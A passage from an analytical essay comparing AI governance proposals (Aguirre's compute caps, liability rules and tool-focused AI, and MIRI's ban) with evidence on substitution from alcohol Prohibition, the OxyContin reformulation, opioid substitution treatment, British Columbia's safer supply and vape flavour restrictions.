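The caps are 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system, which is roughly the output of 100,000 H100s. Aguirre set the training cap above any model that existed in March 2025, and it is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. To help enforce it, chips linked into clusters equivalent to about 1,000 H100s or more would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working. The governor could stop a forbidden training run by withholding permission. An international agency could lower the caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could prove that larger systems were safe.

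Regulation on this scale takes years, so Aguirre would change liability law first. When a product injures someone, the victim often has to show that a particular company was at fault. Developers of systems with all three properties would instead face *strict* liability and pay for harm even if they were careful. Liability would also be *joint and several*, so a victim could claim from any company responsible for the system and leave the companies to divide the bill. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

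A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used less than a tenth of the computing caps. A hospital software company would therefore have a financial reason to sell a diagnostic tool that leaves treatment to doctors, even if an autonomous agent would be easier to build.

This is also why Aguirre thinks a ban is needed to support tools. Like Drexler, he favours building large systems from separate parts that people can inspect. But that may take more engineering than training one enormous network, and without a limit on computing, companies can choose the enormous network. A cap on computing removes that option, which makes the safer design the practical one. It should raise d, the replacement share in the earlier formula, because customers who would have bought a general agent would find mostly tools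 on sale.

Aguirre claims that tools can provide "almost" everything people want from AI. Narrow systems can need little computing. By his figures, AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth. Aguirre accepts that cures for some diseases would arrive later and considers this a real drawback. He argues that humanity could not reverse a disaster but can still build AGI later, once it knows how to do so safely. Building it later would not help the people who died waiting for a cure.

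The boundary between tools and AGI may be hard to maintain. Aguirre admits that pushing one property very far tends to increase the others, and that a highly capable general system may be easy to turn into an agent. Since his test for autonomy includes what a system could easily be made to do, regulators might have to put many general models in RT-3, along with programming agents that companies already sell. He also says only "maybe" to whether people can manage the tools themselves, and he would restrict the release of powerful open-weight models.

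### Alcohol Prohibition

US alcohol Prohibition is a test of the claim that bans always fail. From 1920 to 1933, the United States outlawed making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Because illegal sales went unreported, Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), used statistics on deaths, mental health and crime to estimate consumption. They estimated that it fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years.

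By these estimates, the ban removed most drinking for a short time and about a third of it for longer. Whether it reduced harm depends on what people drank. At the low point, total harm would have fallen unless each remaining drink did more than 3.3 times as much damage as before. Once consumption had partly recovered, drinks 1.4 to 1.7 times as harmful as before would have cancelled the benefit. Consumption barely changed immediately after repeal, so the law may no longer have been reducing drinking much by then, although drinkers may have been slow to change their habits.

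Miron later became more sceptical. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Possible explanations are that demand responded little to price, that the ban made alcohol more attractive, or that illegal sellers kept prices low by avoiding taxes and regulation. Miron found some support for the last. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared deaths from liver disease between states. They found that state bans had made little difference, and that federal measures from before 1920 may explain part of the decline in deaths before national Prohibition. Deaths from liver disease are an imperfect guide to drinking, though, because heavier drinking can take years to kill.

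Prohibition also gave sellers a reason to favour stronger drinks. The economist Mark Thornton calls this the "Iron Law of Prohibition" in *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* (1991), written for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Avoiding detection is an illegal seller's largest cost, and a barrel of beer is harder to hide than the same amount of alcohol in whiskey. Beer prices rose by more than 700% and spirit prices by 270%, so beer became more than twice as expensive relative to spirits. Thornton concludes that people drank more spirits than before the ban.

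The price figures support a shift towards stronger drinks, but they can't show that total harm rose. Spirits also became much more expensive, and people may have drunk less alcohol overall even as more of it came from whiskey. The AI counterpart of whiskey would be a model that gets more ability out of fewer chips. A ban on large training runs would reward secret developers for finding ways to build one, which is one reason MIRI wants to restrict that research too. The comparison is weaker on supply, because advanced AI chips, unlike spirits, can't be made at home with simple equipment.

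Prohibition is therefore poor evidence either that bans never reduce use or that a ban would prevent a single catastrophe. In the example with 10,000 uses, each with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, a ban as effective as Prohibition at its best would leave 3,000 uses and a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe.

### Where the positions part

Supporters of substitutes expect demand to survive a ban and move elsewhere. Gomes has evidence of this for products that already exist, but nobody has built superintelligence yet, so a black market couldn't sell it. A ban might therefore succeed by keeping chips from the builders, even if public demand stayed the same. Demand would still matter if it persuaded a government to leave the treaty or build in secret.

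The two sides also need a substitute to do different things. For a flaw-finding model on sale today, researchers can ask how many customers would otherwise have used a riskier one. Superintelligence has no existing use to replace, so we can learn very little from d. A safer product can then reduce the danger only through b, by making people less eager to build the riskier system. Supporters of a ban can welcome widespread new use of safe tools and still doubt that it would have this effect.

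Both policies depend partly on how useful constrained AI turns out to be. If tools provide almost everything people want, as Aguirre believes, people lose little from a ban on AGI and governments have less reason to cheat. If agents are much better than tools, customers will pay more for them and a ban will be harder to maintain. MIRI's low training limit makes this problem worse, because it would also prevent developers from building large new models as substitutes without an exemption.

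The deepest disagreement is about how developers and states will respond. Bengio expects companies to adopt a safe method once it is also competitive. MIRI expects that anyone who stops alone will be overtaken, and that companies outside a treaty will undercut those inside it. Some of the people building these systems seem to want a way out of this competition. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. That is some evidence that developers would accept limits that also bound their rivals, but signing a request is much easier than cancelling a training run, and a slowdown is a smaller demand than a ban. When world leaders at the UN called for restraint in September, Aguirre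 (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their words and said that practical solutions were needed.

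## Cutting the supply of opioids, and replacing it with medicines

In August 2010 a US drug company replaced a widely misused painkiller with a version that was much harder to misuse. The change is easier to study than alcohol Prohibition, because researchers have an exact date, national records of deaths, and large differences between states in how many people had misused the old pill. People who had misused the old pill also received no substitute, so the case shows where demand goes when a company only cuts off the supply.

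### A pill that was harder to crush

OxyContin is a brand-name pill designed to release oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine, over 12 hours. Each pill therefore contained a large dose, and people who crushed the pill could snort or inject it all at once. On 5 August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping these pills without telling the public. Four days later it began shipping pills that turned gummy when crushed. Patients who swallowed the new pills whole got the same pain relief at the same price.

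The change reduced misuse of the product it targeted. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) report that the number of Americans who said they misused OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. But heroin deaths, which had been fairly steady for a decade, more than tripled over the same four years.

Around 2010, states were also setting up databases to catch excessive prescribing, and Florida was closing clinics that sold opioids to almost anyone. Alpert and colleagues therefore compared states. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common, and they did. Before 2010, there was almost no correlation between a state's OxyContin misuse and its heroin deaths. Afterwards, each percentage-point drop in misuse caused by the new pill led to an estimated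 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people.

Applied to the whole country, their estimates imply that the new pill caused up to 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This is an extrapolation, because comparing states shows only how much more deaths rose in some than in others. Alpert and colleagues found no net effect on total overdose deaths. They are less sure of their estimates for prescription opioid deaths, which had already been rising faster in the states with the most misuse.

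In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) instead searched national data for the date when each trend most likely changed. Oxycodone shipments stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began climbing the following month. None of the seven other opioids that federal authorities track turned downwards at that time, which is evidence against a general crackdown as the cause.

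Evans and colleagues also sorted states into four groups by their oxycodone supply before 2010 and their number of heroin deaths, a rough measure of how easy heroin was to buy. Heroin deaths rose most in states that were high on both. They write in their summary that a heroin death replaced every opioid death prevented, but their national data only failed to rule this out and did not show that it happened. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the change in every group except the states high on both. Cutting supply may therefore have saved some lives for a while in places where heroin was hard to find.

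A cut in supply can fail even if many people quit. Let m be the share of the lost use that moves to another product, and r the harm of that product relative to the old one. Each lost use then changes total harm by

h·(m·r − 1)

so harm falls only if m·r is below one. If heroin were three times as deadly as crushed OxyContin, the gain would disappear once a third of the lost use had moved to heroin. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment programmes, of whom 33% had replaced it with other drugs. Seven in ten of those had gone to heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs altogether. The sample is small and leaves out anyone who quit without treatment, so it probably understates how many people stopped.

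### Where the demand went

*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) argues that earlier researchers had overlooked the closest substitute, other companies' generic oxycodone, which people could still crush. The national data used in earlier studies did not separate it from OxyContin. Zhang and Guth could tell them apart after the Washington Post won access to records of every pain pill sold in the United States. OxyContin made up only 3% of the oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, and about 20% of the oxycodone by strength.

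Zhang and Guth roughly calculate that generic oxycodone replaced 68% of the fall in OxyContin sales in metropolitan areas where OxyContin misuse had been high. Heroin deaths later rose in areas with a lot of generic oxycodone, whether or not they had much OxyContin, and the rise was not statistically significant until 2012. When Zhang and Guth left generic oxycodone out of their analysis, they got the same result as the earlier studies. They conclude that the new OxyContin pill had no overall effect on deaths from heroin or from opioids generally.

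This challenge also has weaknesses. Zhang and Guth had no local survey of misuse, so they estimated it from local sales and state-level survey data. Alpert and colleagues had also accounted for painkiller misuse in general and still found that the rise in heroin deaths followed OxyContin misuse specifically, though they could not isolate generic oxycodone. Researchers therefore still dispute how much of the heroin epidemic the new pill caused. But both sides find that many users switched to another opioid, and neither finds that the change reduced overall overdose deaths.

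Some users moved twice. Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, followed sales of Opana ER, another high-dose opioid pill that was easy to crush. Its use roughly doubled in the 18 months after OxyContin changed, by an amount equal to about 41% of the national fall in OxyContin. In Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan it replaced nearly all of the fall, and in Maine and Hawaii only about 3%. (This figure and Zhang and Guth's 68% cover different places, so they can't be added together.)

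In February 2012 the manufacturer of Opana ER made that pill harder to crush as well. States where its use had become common then saw another rise in heroin deaths. Graham and colleagues estimate that if Opana ER had not been available as a stepping stone, the rise in heroin deaths between 2009 and 2016 would have been up to a third smaller. They recommend that policymakers consider every likely substitute before a company changes a drug, and steer demand towards the least harmful ones.

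Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison between states to 2017 and found that the switch to the new pill had increased overdose deaths. A state one standard deviation higher in earlier OxyContin misuse had an estimated 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017 as a result. First-time admissions for heroin treatment had also risen more in such states, which suggests that the switch had not reduced new addictions, even though a pill that is harder to misuse should create fewer of them.

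Most of the extra deaths involved fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times stronger than heroin. Powell and Pacula think that a larger illegal market gave sellers a reason to add cheap fentanyl to heroin and then to cocaine. Cocaine deaths that did not involve synthetic opioids hardly changed, which supports this explanation. But deaths in 2017 are harder to attribute to a change made in 2010 than deaths in 2011 are. The method assumes that, without the new pill, deaths would have followed similar paths in states with high and low OxyContin misuse, but fentanyl may have reached some states earlier for unrelated reasons.

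### How methadone and buprenorphine work

Alpert told the American Economic Association that treating the demand for opioids might work better than disrupting the supply of one drug. The main treatments, methadone and buprenorphine, are opioids themselves. They relieve withdrawal and craving by acting on the same brain receptors as heroin. Heroin reaches the brain quickly and wears off within hours, so the user has to find another dose. A daily dose of methadone, usually taken as a drink, takes effect slowly and lasts until the next day. The patient feels much less of a high and doesn't spend the day trying to avoid withdrawal.

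Methadone is a *full agonist*, which means it can activate the receptors completely, as heroin does. A large enough dose can therefore stop a person's breathing. Buprenorphine is a *partial agonist* and activates them only partly. Beyond a certain dose, taking more does little to slow breathing further, so an overdose is less likely to kill. But buprenorphine is less effective at keeping patients in treatment, according to *Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo, Barrio and colleagues, 2017).

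The slowness that makes methadone useful also makes it dangerous at first. Sordo and colleagues give its average half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of it, as 22 hours. About 47% of a dose is therefore still in the body when the patient takes the next one a day later. If the dose stays the same, the amount in the body after each dose climbs towards

1 / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 1.9

times the first dose, and gets most of the way there within five days. A dose that was safe on Monday may be too much by Friday, especially for someone who is still using heroin.

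### Deaths in and out of treatment

Sordo and colleagues combined 19 studies that followed people who had started treatment, and compared death rates during treatment with those after they left. The studies covered 122,885 people on methadone and 15,831 on buprenorphine.

| Deaths from any cause per 1,000 people per year | Methadone | Buprenorphine |
|---|---|---|
| In treatment, overall | 11.3 | 4.3 |
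| Out of treatment, overall | 36.1 | 9.5 |
| First four weeks of treatment | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| Rest of treatment | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| First four weeks after leaving | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Later, out of treatment | 13.5 | 10.9 |

The overall rates don't match the average of the rates for separate periods because they come from more studies, including one of HIV-positive patients with very high death rates. Overdose deaths were nearly five times as common out of methadone treatment as in it, a larger difference than for deaths from all causes.

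*Association of opioid agonist treatment with all-cause mortality* (Santo, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found similar results with far more data. In 36 studies of almost 750,000 people, the death rate in treatment was 47% of the rate outside it. In the four weeks after leaving, people died at six times the rate of those in treatment. People lose their tolerance during treatment, so a dose of heroin they once survived can kill them.

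These studies compare periods in and out of treatment, and people do not leave treatment at random. Someone may quit because of a relapse, a new illness or the loss of a home, any of which could itself be fatal. The advantage of treatment stayed the same or grew when researchers adjusted for measured differences, but most had recorded those differences only at the start. Santo and colleagues also found 28% fewer cancer deaths during treatment. Methadone has no obvious way to prevent cancer, so some of the overall difference probably reflects better medical care or better health among people who stay.

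A short course of treatment could do more harm than good because of the danger after leaving. Suppose the methadone rates in the table are causal, and the person would otherwise have faced the long-run rate of 13.5. Then the extra risk in the month after leaving cancels the benefit of roughly the first three months of treatment, and only a longer stay reduces overall risk. This is probably too pessimistic, because people often start treatment in a crisis, when their risk without it would be well above 13.5. But a substitute that people soon abandon may still save few lives.

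Treatment can also keep working while deaths rise. *Cohort Profile*, a description of linked Scottish health records, reports that drug-related deaths in a group of people treated for opioid dependence more than tripled, from 6.4 per 1,000 people per year in 2011–12 to 21.5 in 2019–20. The risk rose both in and out of treatment, but on average it was 70% lower in treatment than out of it.

France shows what may happen when almost anyone who wants a substitute can get it. From 1995 the French government let any registered doctor prescribe buprenorphine without special training or a licence. The psychiatrist Marc Auriacombe and colleagues reported in 2004 that about 65,000 people a year were receiving it and that deaths from opioid overdose had fallen by 79%. It is hard to attribute such a large national fall to healthier people choosing treatment. But France also expanded methadone treatment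 and access to clean needles in the same period, and there was no control group. Some of the buprenorphine was also misused, and Auriacombe and colleagues thought that up to a fifth of patients might be injecting it.

### How close a substitute has to be

Some people keep injecting street heroin despite treatment with methadone, so several countries have tried giving them pharmaceutical heroin. Patients inject it at a clinic, supervised by nurses who can revive them if they overdose, and take none of it home.

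In a Canadian trial published in 2009, Eugenia Oviedo-Joekes and colleagues randomly assigned such people to injected heroin or oral methadone. After a year, 88% of the heroin group were still in addiction treatment, compared with 54% of the methadone group. Illicit drug use and other illegal activity also fell more often in the heroin group. Because the assignment was random, differences in motivation or health are unlikely to explain these results. The heroin was still dangerous, and clinic staff were there to treat the ten patients who overdosed after injecting it and the six who had seizures.

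A British trial led by John Strang, published in 2010, helps show what these patients wanted. It gave patients injected heroin, injected methadone or oral methadone. The researchers counted a patient as a success if at least half of their urine tests in months four to six showed no street heroin. Of the patients on injected heroin, 72% succeeded, compared with 39% on injected methadone and 27% on oral methadone. The difference between the two methadone groups could have been due to chance, so most of heroin's advantage came from the drug itself rather than from being able to inject.

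For these patients, a substitute had to have nearly the same effect as street heroin. Most of its safety came from known purity, a measured dose and supervision by a nurse. But the trials recruited only people for whom ordinary treatment had failed, so they don't show that most heroin users need heroin. They measured street drug use and whether patients stayed in treatment, and were far too small to show a difference in deaths. To keep the heroin from leaving the clinics, patients had to come in for every dose, often more than once a day, which limits how many people will use the clinics.

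### Safer supply in British Columbia

British Columbia tried a cheaper and less supervised version. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, the province issued guidance that let doctors prescribe opioids and stimulants as alternatives to street drugs, a policy known as *safer supply*. The usual opioid was hydromorphone, in tablets that many patients took home. By then much of the province's illegal supply contained fentanyl, and the policy aimed to give patients drugs whose strength they knew. Patients did not have to stop using street drugs.

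*Effect of Risk Mitigation Guidance for opioid and stimulant dispensations on mortality* (Slaunwhite, Min and colleagues, 2024) followed 5,882 recipients until August 2021 and compared them with similar people who had received no such prescription. In the week after collecting at least one day's opioids, recipients had a 61% lower risk of death from any cause and a 55% lower risk of death from overdose, according to a summary by the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service in Britain. The research centre Advancing Health (2024) reports that people who received four or more days' supply in a week had a 91% lower death rate. The prescriptions had no clear effect on hospital and emergency visits, and the effect of stimulant prescriptions on deaths was unclear.

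The larger effect seen with a larger supply could mean that the tablets protect people, or that people with more stable lives collect them more reliably. Matching recipients with similar people reduces this problem but can't remove it, because health records don't show whether someone had a bad week. Recipients also saw doctors more often, which could have saved some of them even without the tablets.

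Hai Nguyen and colleagues compared British Columbia as a whole with provinces that had no such policy, and found that hospital admissions for opioid poisoning rose by an additional 3.2 per 100,000 people after the policy began. CTV News, in *Studies on B.C. safer supply emerge, finding different answers to different questions*, reported this as a relative increase of almost 63%. The study found no statistically significant change in deaths. In a commentary on the study, *British Columbia’s “Safer Opioid Supply” Policy Associated With Increased Opioid-related Hospitalizations*, Fox (2024) suggests that admissions may have risen because prescribed opioids reached other people, or because the illegal supply changed differently in British Columbia than elsewhere.

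*Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses* (2025), a second study led by Nguyen, used data up to the end of 2023 and a weighted comparison with other provinces. It attributed an increase of 1.66 hospital admissions per 100,000 people to safer supply. The Saskatchewan radio station CJME reported this as a 33% rise, which grew to 58% after British Columbia also stopped prosecuting people for possessing small amounts of drugs in 2023. The estimate for safer supply was about half the earlier one, which suggests that it depends a good deal on the period and the method of comparison. Both studies found an increase, but a province-wide comparison can't show whether the people admitted had taken prescribed tablets.

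The authors of both 2024 studies told CTV News that their results do not conflict, because they asked different questions. The number of recipients helps to explain this. Only 7.6% of people with opioid use disorder in the province received safer-supply opioids, according to *The Impact of Prescribed Opioid and Stimulant Safer Supply on Population Health*, a summary published by the province's First Nations Health Authority. If they had the same risk as everyone else to begin with, and the policy cut it by 61% all year round, deaths among all people with the disorder would fall by

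0.076 × 0.61 ≈ 4.6%

A province-wide study could easily miss a change that small. A 5% rise in deaths among the other 92% would also cancel it. Safer supply could therefore protect the people who received it and still fail to reduce deaths overall, either because it reached too few people or because it harmed others slightly.

### Leakage and witnessed doses

If safer supply did cause the extra hospital admissions, most were probably among people without a prescription, since Slaunwhite and colleagues found no link between the prescriptions and recipients' own hospital visits. Leakage could explain this. Someone used to fentanyl may find hydromorphone too weak and sell the tablets to buy fentanyl, which leaves the seller no safer and puts the tablets in somebody else's hands.

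How much harm leaked tablets do depends on who buys them. Someone who would otherwise have taken fentanyl is better off with a tablet of known strength, so some leaked tablets may save lives, but a teenager who has never used opioids is worse off. Leaked tablets therefore have their own replacement share in the earlier formula, which none of these studies measured. The 2025 study raises the possibility that decriminalisation made leakage easier by reducing stigma and penalties.

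In February 2025 the provincial government announced that new patients would have to take their doses in front of a health professional, and that existing patients would move to the same system. Earlier that month the opposition had published a briefing in which the health ministry acknowledged that traffickers were obtaining a significant share of prescribed opioids. The briefing is good evidence that opioids were diverted, but it does not show how many poisonings the diverted tablets caused.

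Witnessed doses should prevent most leakage, but they make the tablets much less attractive. Hydromorphone wears off in a few hours, so patients who rely on it have to come in several times a day, while methadone patients need to come in only once. Some will give up and return to fentanyl. The new rule therefore reduces the harm from leaked tablets, but probably also the number of people who use the substitute. Slaunwhite and colleagues studied patients under the old rules, so their estimates may not apply to those who remain under the new one.

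The trend in deaths does not settle the matter either. Lisa Lapointe, the province's former chief coroner, objected that the 2025 study stopped at the end of 2023 and missed a 13% fall in toxic drug deaths in 2024 (Canadian Press, *Decriminalization supporters question B.C. drug study that links policy to overdoses*, 2025). But overdose deaths fell even faster that year in the United States, which had no comparable policy, so safer supply may have had little to do with the province's decline. The decline also began before the province required witnessed doses in February 2025, so a further fall after that date would not by itself show that the new rule had worked.

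## Selling safer nicotine products on the open market

Doctors decide who gets methadone, but in many rich countries any adult can buy electronic cigarettes, or vapes. The companies that sell vapes earn more as more people use them. Vapes show what happens when companies promote a safer product to everyone they can reach, including people who have never smoked.

### Nicotine without smoke

Smokers mostly want nicotine, an addictive drug that reaches the brain within seconds of a puff. Most of the harm from smoking comes from burning the tobacco, which produces carbon monoxide, tar and dozens of substances known to cause cancer. A vape heats a liquid containing nicotine and flavourings into a mist without burning anything. Nicotine still has risks, especially in pregnancy, and most people who vape regularly become dependent on it.

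Experts disagree about how much less harmful vaping is than smoking. In 2016 Britain's Royal College of Physicians judged that vaping's long-term harm was unlikely to exceed 5% of smoking's. A 2022 review for the English government considered that estimate broadly accurate over the short and medium term, but preferred to say that vaping has "a small fraction" of the risks. The US National Academies concluded in 2018 that smokers who switch completely take in much less of many toxic substances, but gave no percentage. *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products* (Davis, Friedman and Pesko, 2026) cites a survey in which experts, on average, put vaping's effect on quality-adjusted life expectancy at 37% of smoking's.

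Both percentages are judgements. The 5% figure draws heavily on a 2014 exercise in which a panel scored nicotine products for harm. The Lancet criticised the exercise for its thin evidence and for some participants' links to industry. Vapes have been widely available for less than 20 years, and lung cancer usually takes longer than that to develop. Products also differ, and Australian authorities have reported overdoses from illegal vapes laced with nitazenes, a group of very strong synthetic opioids.

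When smokers cut down without quitting, their risk of heart disease and stroke falls less sharply than the number of cigarettes they smoke. A 2018 analysis in the BMJ found that smoking one cigarette a day carries around half the extra risk of smoking 20. A person who replaces 19 of 20 daily cigarettes with vaping therefore keeps much of that extra risk.

### How many smokers switch

*A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy* (Hajek, Phillips-Waller and Przulj, 2019) compared vapes with nicotine-replacement products in 886 smokers who had gone to English stop-smoking services for help. Half got a refillable vape and one bottle of liquid, and bought their own supplies after that. The other half got up to three months of free patches, gum, sprays or similar products of their choice, and 88% of these smokers used two or more together. Everyone had weekly counselling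 for at least four weeks. After a year, the researchers checked claims of abstinence with a breath test and counted anyone they could not check as still smoking.

In the trial, more people stopped smoking with vapes than with nicotine replacement, but fewer stopped using nicotine altogether. In the vape group, 18.0% had stopped smoking for the year, compared with 9.9% in the nicotine-replacement group. However, 63 of the 79 people who quit smoking in the vape group were still vaping, while only 4 of the 44 in the other group were still using nicotine replacement. After a year, at most 16 people given vapes had given up both cigarettes and vaping, while at least 31 people given nicotine replacement were using neither cigarettes nor either substitute.

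Of the 173 people in the vape group who were still vaping after a year, 110 did not meet the trial's test for having stopped smoking, though some of them had cut down. Participants knew which product they had, so those given patches may have tried less hard if they had hoped for a vape. Hajek and colleagues tried to limit this by recruiting only people without a strong preference.

Later trials found a similar but smaller difference. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research, updated its review in August 2026 to cover 80 studies of 29,861 adult smokers. According to Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, 8 to 10 of every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine vapes stop smoking for at least six months, compared with 6 using nicotine replacement and 5 with counselling alone or no support. Cochrane is confident that vapes work better than nicotine replacement,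 but less sure how they compare with no support. A respiratory pharmacist quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* objects that the trials used varied regimens, so they do not show that vapes work better than the best combination of a patch and a faster-acting product.

Even with the better substitute, about nine in ten smokers fail on any one attempt to quit. Misunderstanding of the risks may put off others who might have switched. In a 2026 survey by the British charity Action on Smoking and Health, reported in The Pharmaceutical Journal, 54% of adults thought vaping was at least as harmful as smoking.

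### Young people who never smoked

The trials provide no evidence about people who take up vaping without ever having smoked. Juul, an American company, sold a small, sleek vape with a strong dose of nicotine and flavours such as mango. As its sales grew rapidly, the share of US high-school students who had vaped in the past month rose from about 12% in 2017 to 27.5% in 2019. Juul later agreed to pay more than $400 million to settle claims by US states that it had marketed to minors.

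For teenagers who would never have smoked, all the harm from vaping is extra, and the harm would be greater if vaping also led them to cigarettes. A 2017 analysis led by Samir Soneji pooled nine studies that followed young people who had not yet smoked. About 30% of those who had tried vaping went on to try smoking, compared with 8% of the rest. Vaping may lead to smoking by teaching people to inhale and making them dependent on nicotine, which cigarettes also supply.

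The same pattern could appear if teenagers who like taking risks are drawn to both products. Suppose 20 in every 100 teenagers like taking risks. Half of these 20 vape, and 40% of both the vapers and the non-vapers among them later smoke. Among the other 80, 5% vape and 5% later smoke, again whether they vape or not. Vaping causes no smoking in this example, but 30% of all vapers become smokers, compared with 9% of non-vapers. Researchers adjust for the differences they can measure, such as whether a teenager's friends smoke, but they cannot measure every reason someone is drawn to nicotine.

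National trends make it unlikely that vaping greatly increased smoking among US high-school students. Between 2011 and 2019, the share who had smoked in the past month fell from about 16% to 6%, while the share who had vaped rose from under 2% to 27.5%. Vaping could still have led some students to smoke, but other causes must have reduced smoking by more.

### Restricting flavours

Making vapes less attractive should reduce smoking if vaping leads people to smoke, and increase smoking if vapes replace cigarettes. Several US states have restricted flavoured vapes, so researchers can compare them with states that have not.

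*Flavored e-cigarette sales restrictions and young adult tobacco use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024) used surveys of 242,154 people aged 18 to 29 from 2016 to 2023. In states that restricted flavored e-cigarette sales, daily vaping fell by 3.6 percentage points and daily smoking rose by 2.2, relative to states without restrictions. This implies a replacement share of about 0.6, or roughly six extra daily smokers for every ten fewer daily vapers. Both estimates are uncertain, and the share could be as low as 0.2 at the ends of their confidence intervals.

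Sales data support a similar conclusion. *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions’ Effects on Tobacco Product Sales* (Friedman, Liber and colleagues, 2026) found that the restrictions led to 11 to 15 extra cigarettes being sold for each small vape pod that went unsold. Juul marketed its pods, which were the same size, as roughly equal to a pack of 20 cigarettes. If that is right, cigarettes replaced between 55% and 75% of the lost vaping. The cigarette brands that gained sales included some that underage smokers favour.

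Canada has stricter tobacco laws than the United States, including a ban on menthol cigarettes, so smokers there have fewer attractive cigarettes to return to. Three provinces banned flavoured vapes and three others restricted them to adult-only vape shops, some with exemptions for mint and menthol. Davis and colleagues estimate that these rules raised cigarette sales by 9.6%. Sales of tobacco-flavoured and unflavoured vapes more than doubled in petrol stations and convenience stores, so many vapers accepted a blander product. The vape data exclude specialist shops and online sellers, and the cigarette figures cover shipments to wholesalers and retailers instead of purchases by smokers.

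Older studies were less consistent. A 2022 review, *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions on flavoured electronic nicotine delivery*, found two US studies in which cigarette sales rose after flavour restrictions, one in which they were flat and one in which they fell. The fall was in San Francisco, which had restricted all flavoured tobacco products, including menthol cigarettes. Cigarette sales there fell by 23%, but they also fell by 22% in San Diego, which had no such restriction.

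Flavour restrictions are mainly meant to protect teenagers, but how well they do so is also unclear. *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use* found that the restrictions cut frequent vaping among US school students by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. A study described in the 2026 review *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes* found that restrictions halved the number of people aged 18 to 24 who started vaping, but had no significant effect on those aged 12 to 17. Teenagers already buy vapes illegally, so restricting what legal shops sell may not affect them.

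These studies suggest that young people treat vapes and cigarettes as alternatives. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which 15 of 21 population studies linked restrictions on vapes to more youth smoking. Many of the leading papers share authors, though, and they measure effects over a few years, so they would miss someone who starts vaping at 15 and turns to cigarettes at 30.

### When total harm falls

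By the formula used earlier, a substitute reduces harm only if its replacement share, d, exceeds its relative harm, s/h. In a US government survey, about 40% of American adults who vaped in 2021 were former smokers, 30% had never smoked, and the rest still smoked. If every former smoker would otherwise still be smoking, and vaping replaced no cigarettes for anyone else, d would be about 0.4.

The table shows the change in harm from 1,000 people vaping for a year, where one person smoking for a year counts as 1.

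| Replacement share | Vaping is 5% as harmful as smoking | Vaping is 37% as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −150 | +170 |
| 0.4 | −350 | −30 |
| 0.6 | −550 | −230 |

If the 5% estimate is right, vaping reduces harm even when 80% of vapers are new users. At 37%, it increases harm once more than 63% are new users.

The split between former smokers and new users is only a rough guide to d. Some former smokers would have quit anyway, which makes d lower than the split suggests. Some young people who have never smoked would have started if vapes had not existed, which makes it higher. The second effect could explain why Friedman and colleagues found a ratio near 0.6 for an age group in which many vapers have never smoked. At that ratio, restricting flavours lowers total harm only if vaping is more than about 60% as harmful as smoking.

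New users may also vape for longer because they start younger. If the 600 people who are not former smokers vape for twice as many years as the 400 who are, d falls from 0.4 to 0.25. Vaping would still reduce harm at 5%, but not at 37%.

### Australia's pharmacy-only vapes

Australia has tried to restrict vapes to smokers. Since 2024, only pharmacies have been allowed to sell them. Adults can buy up to a month's supply without a prescription after speaking to a pharmacist. According to the *Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner Report 2024-25* (2025), from the official who coordinates action against the illegal trade, legal vapes must also be reusable, come in plain packaging and taste of mint, menthol or tobacco.

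Few people in Australia buy legal vapes from pharmacies. The ITEC Commissioner's office estimates that 95.7% of vapes sold in the country are illegal, according to Clearing the Air's *Australian Senate committee calls for wider legal vape sales* (2026). The commissioner does not think price is the reason, because illegal vapes differ so much from legal ones. Illegal vapes are easy to find, and sellers do not check buyers' ages. Pharmacy vapes have to compete with them as well as with cigarettes.

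A Senate committee led by the opposition Liberals concluded in August 2026 that the 2024 pharmacy rule had pushed consumers to the black market, and recommended rules like New Zealand's, which let shops sell regulated vapes. That overstates the pharmacy rule's effect, because illegal sellers were already supplying most of the market under the earlier rule, which required a prescription for nicotine vapes. The committee also heard that competition for the illegal nicotine trade had been linked to more than 200 firebombings and at least three deaths. Much of that trade is in cigarettes, which are profitable to smuggle because tax makes up A$30.57 of the typical A$42.99 price of a legal pack.

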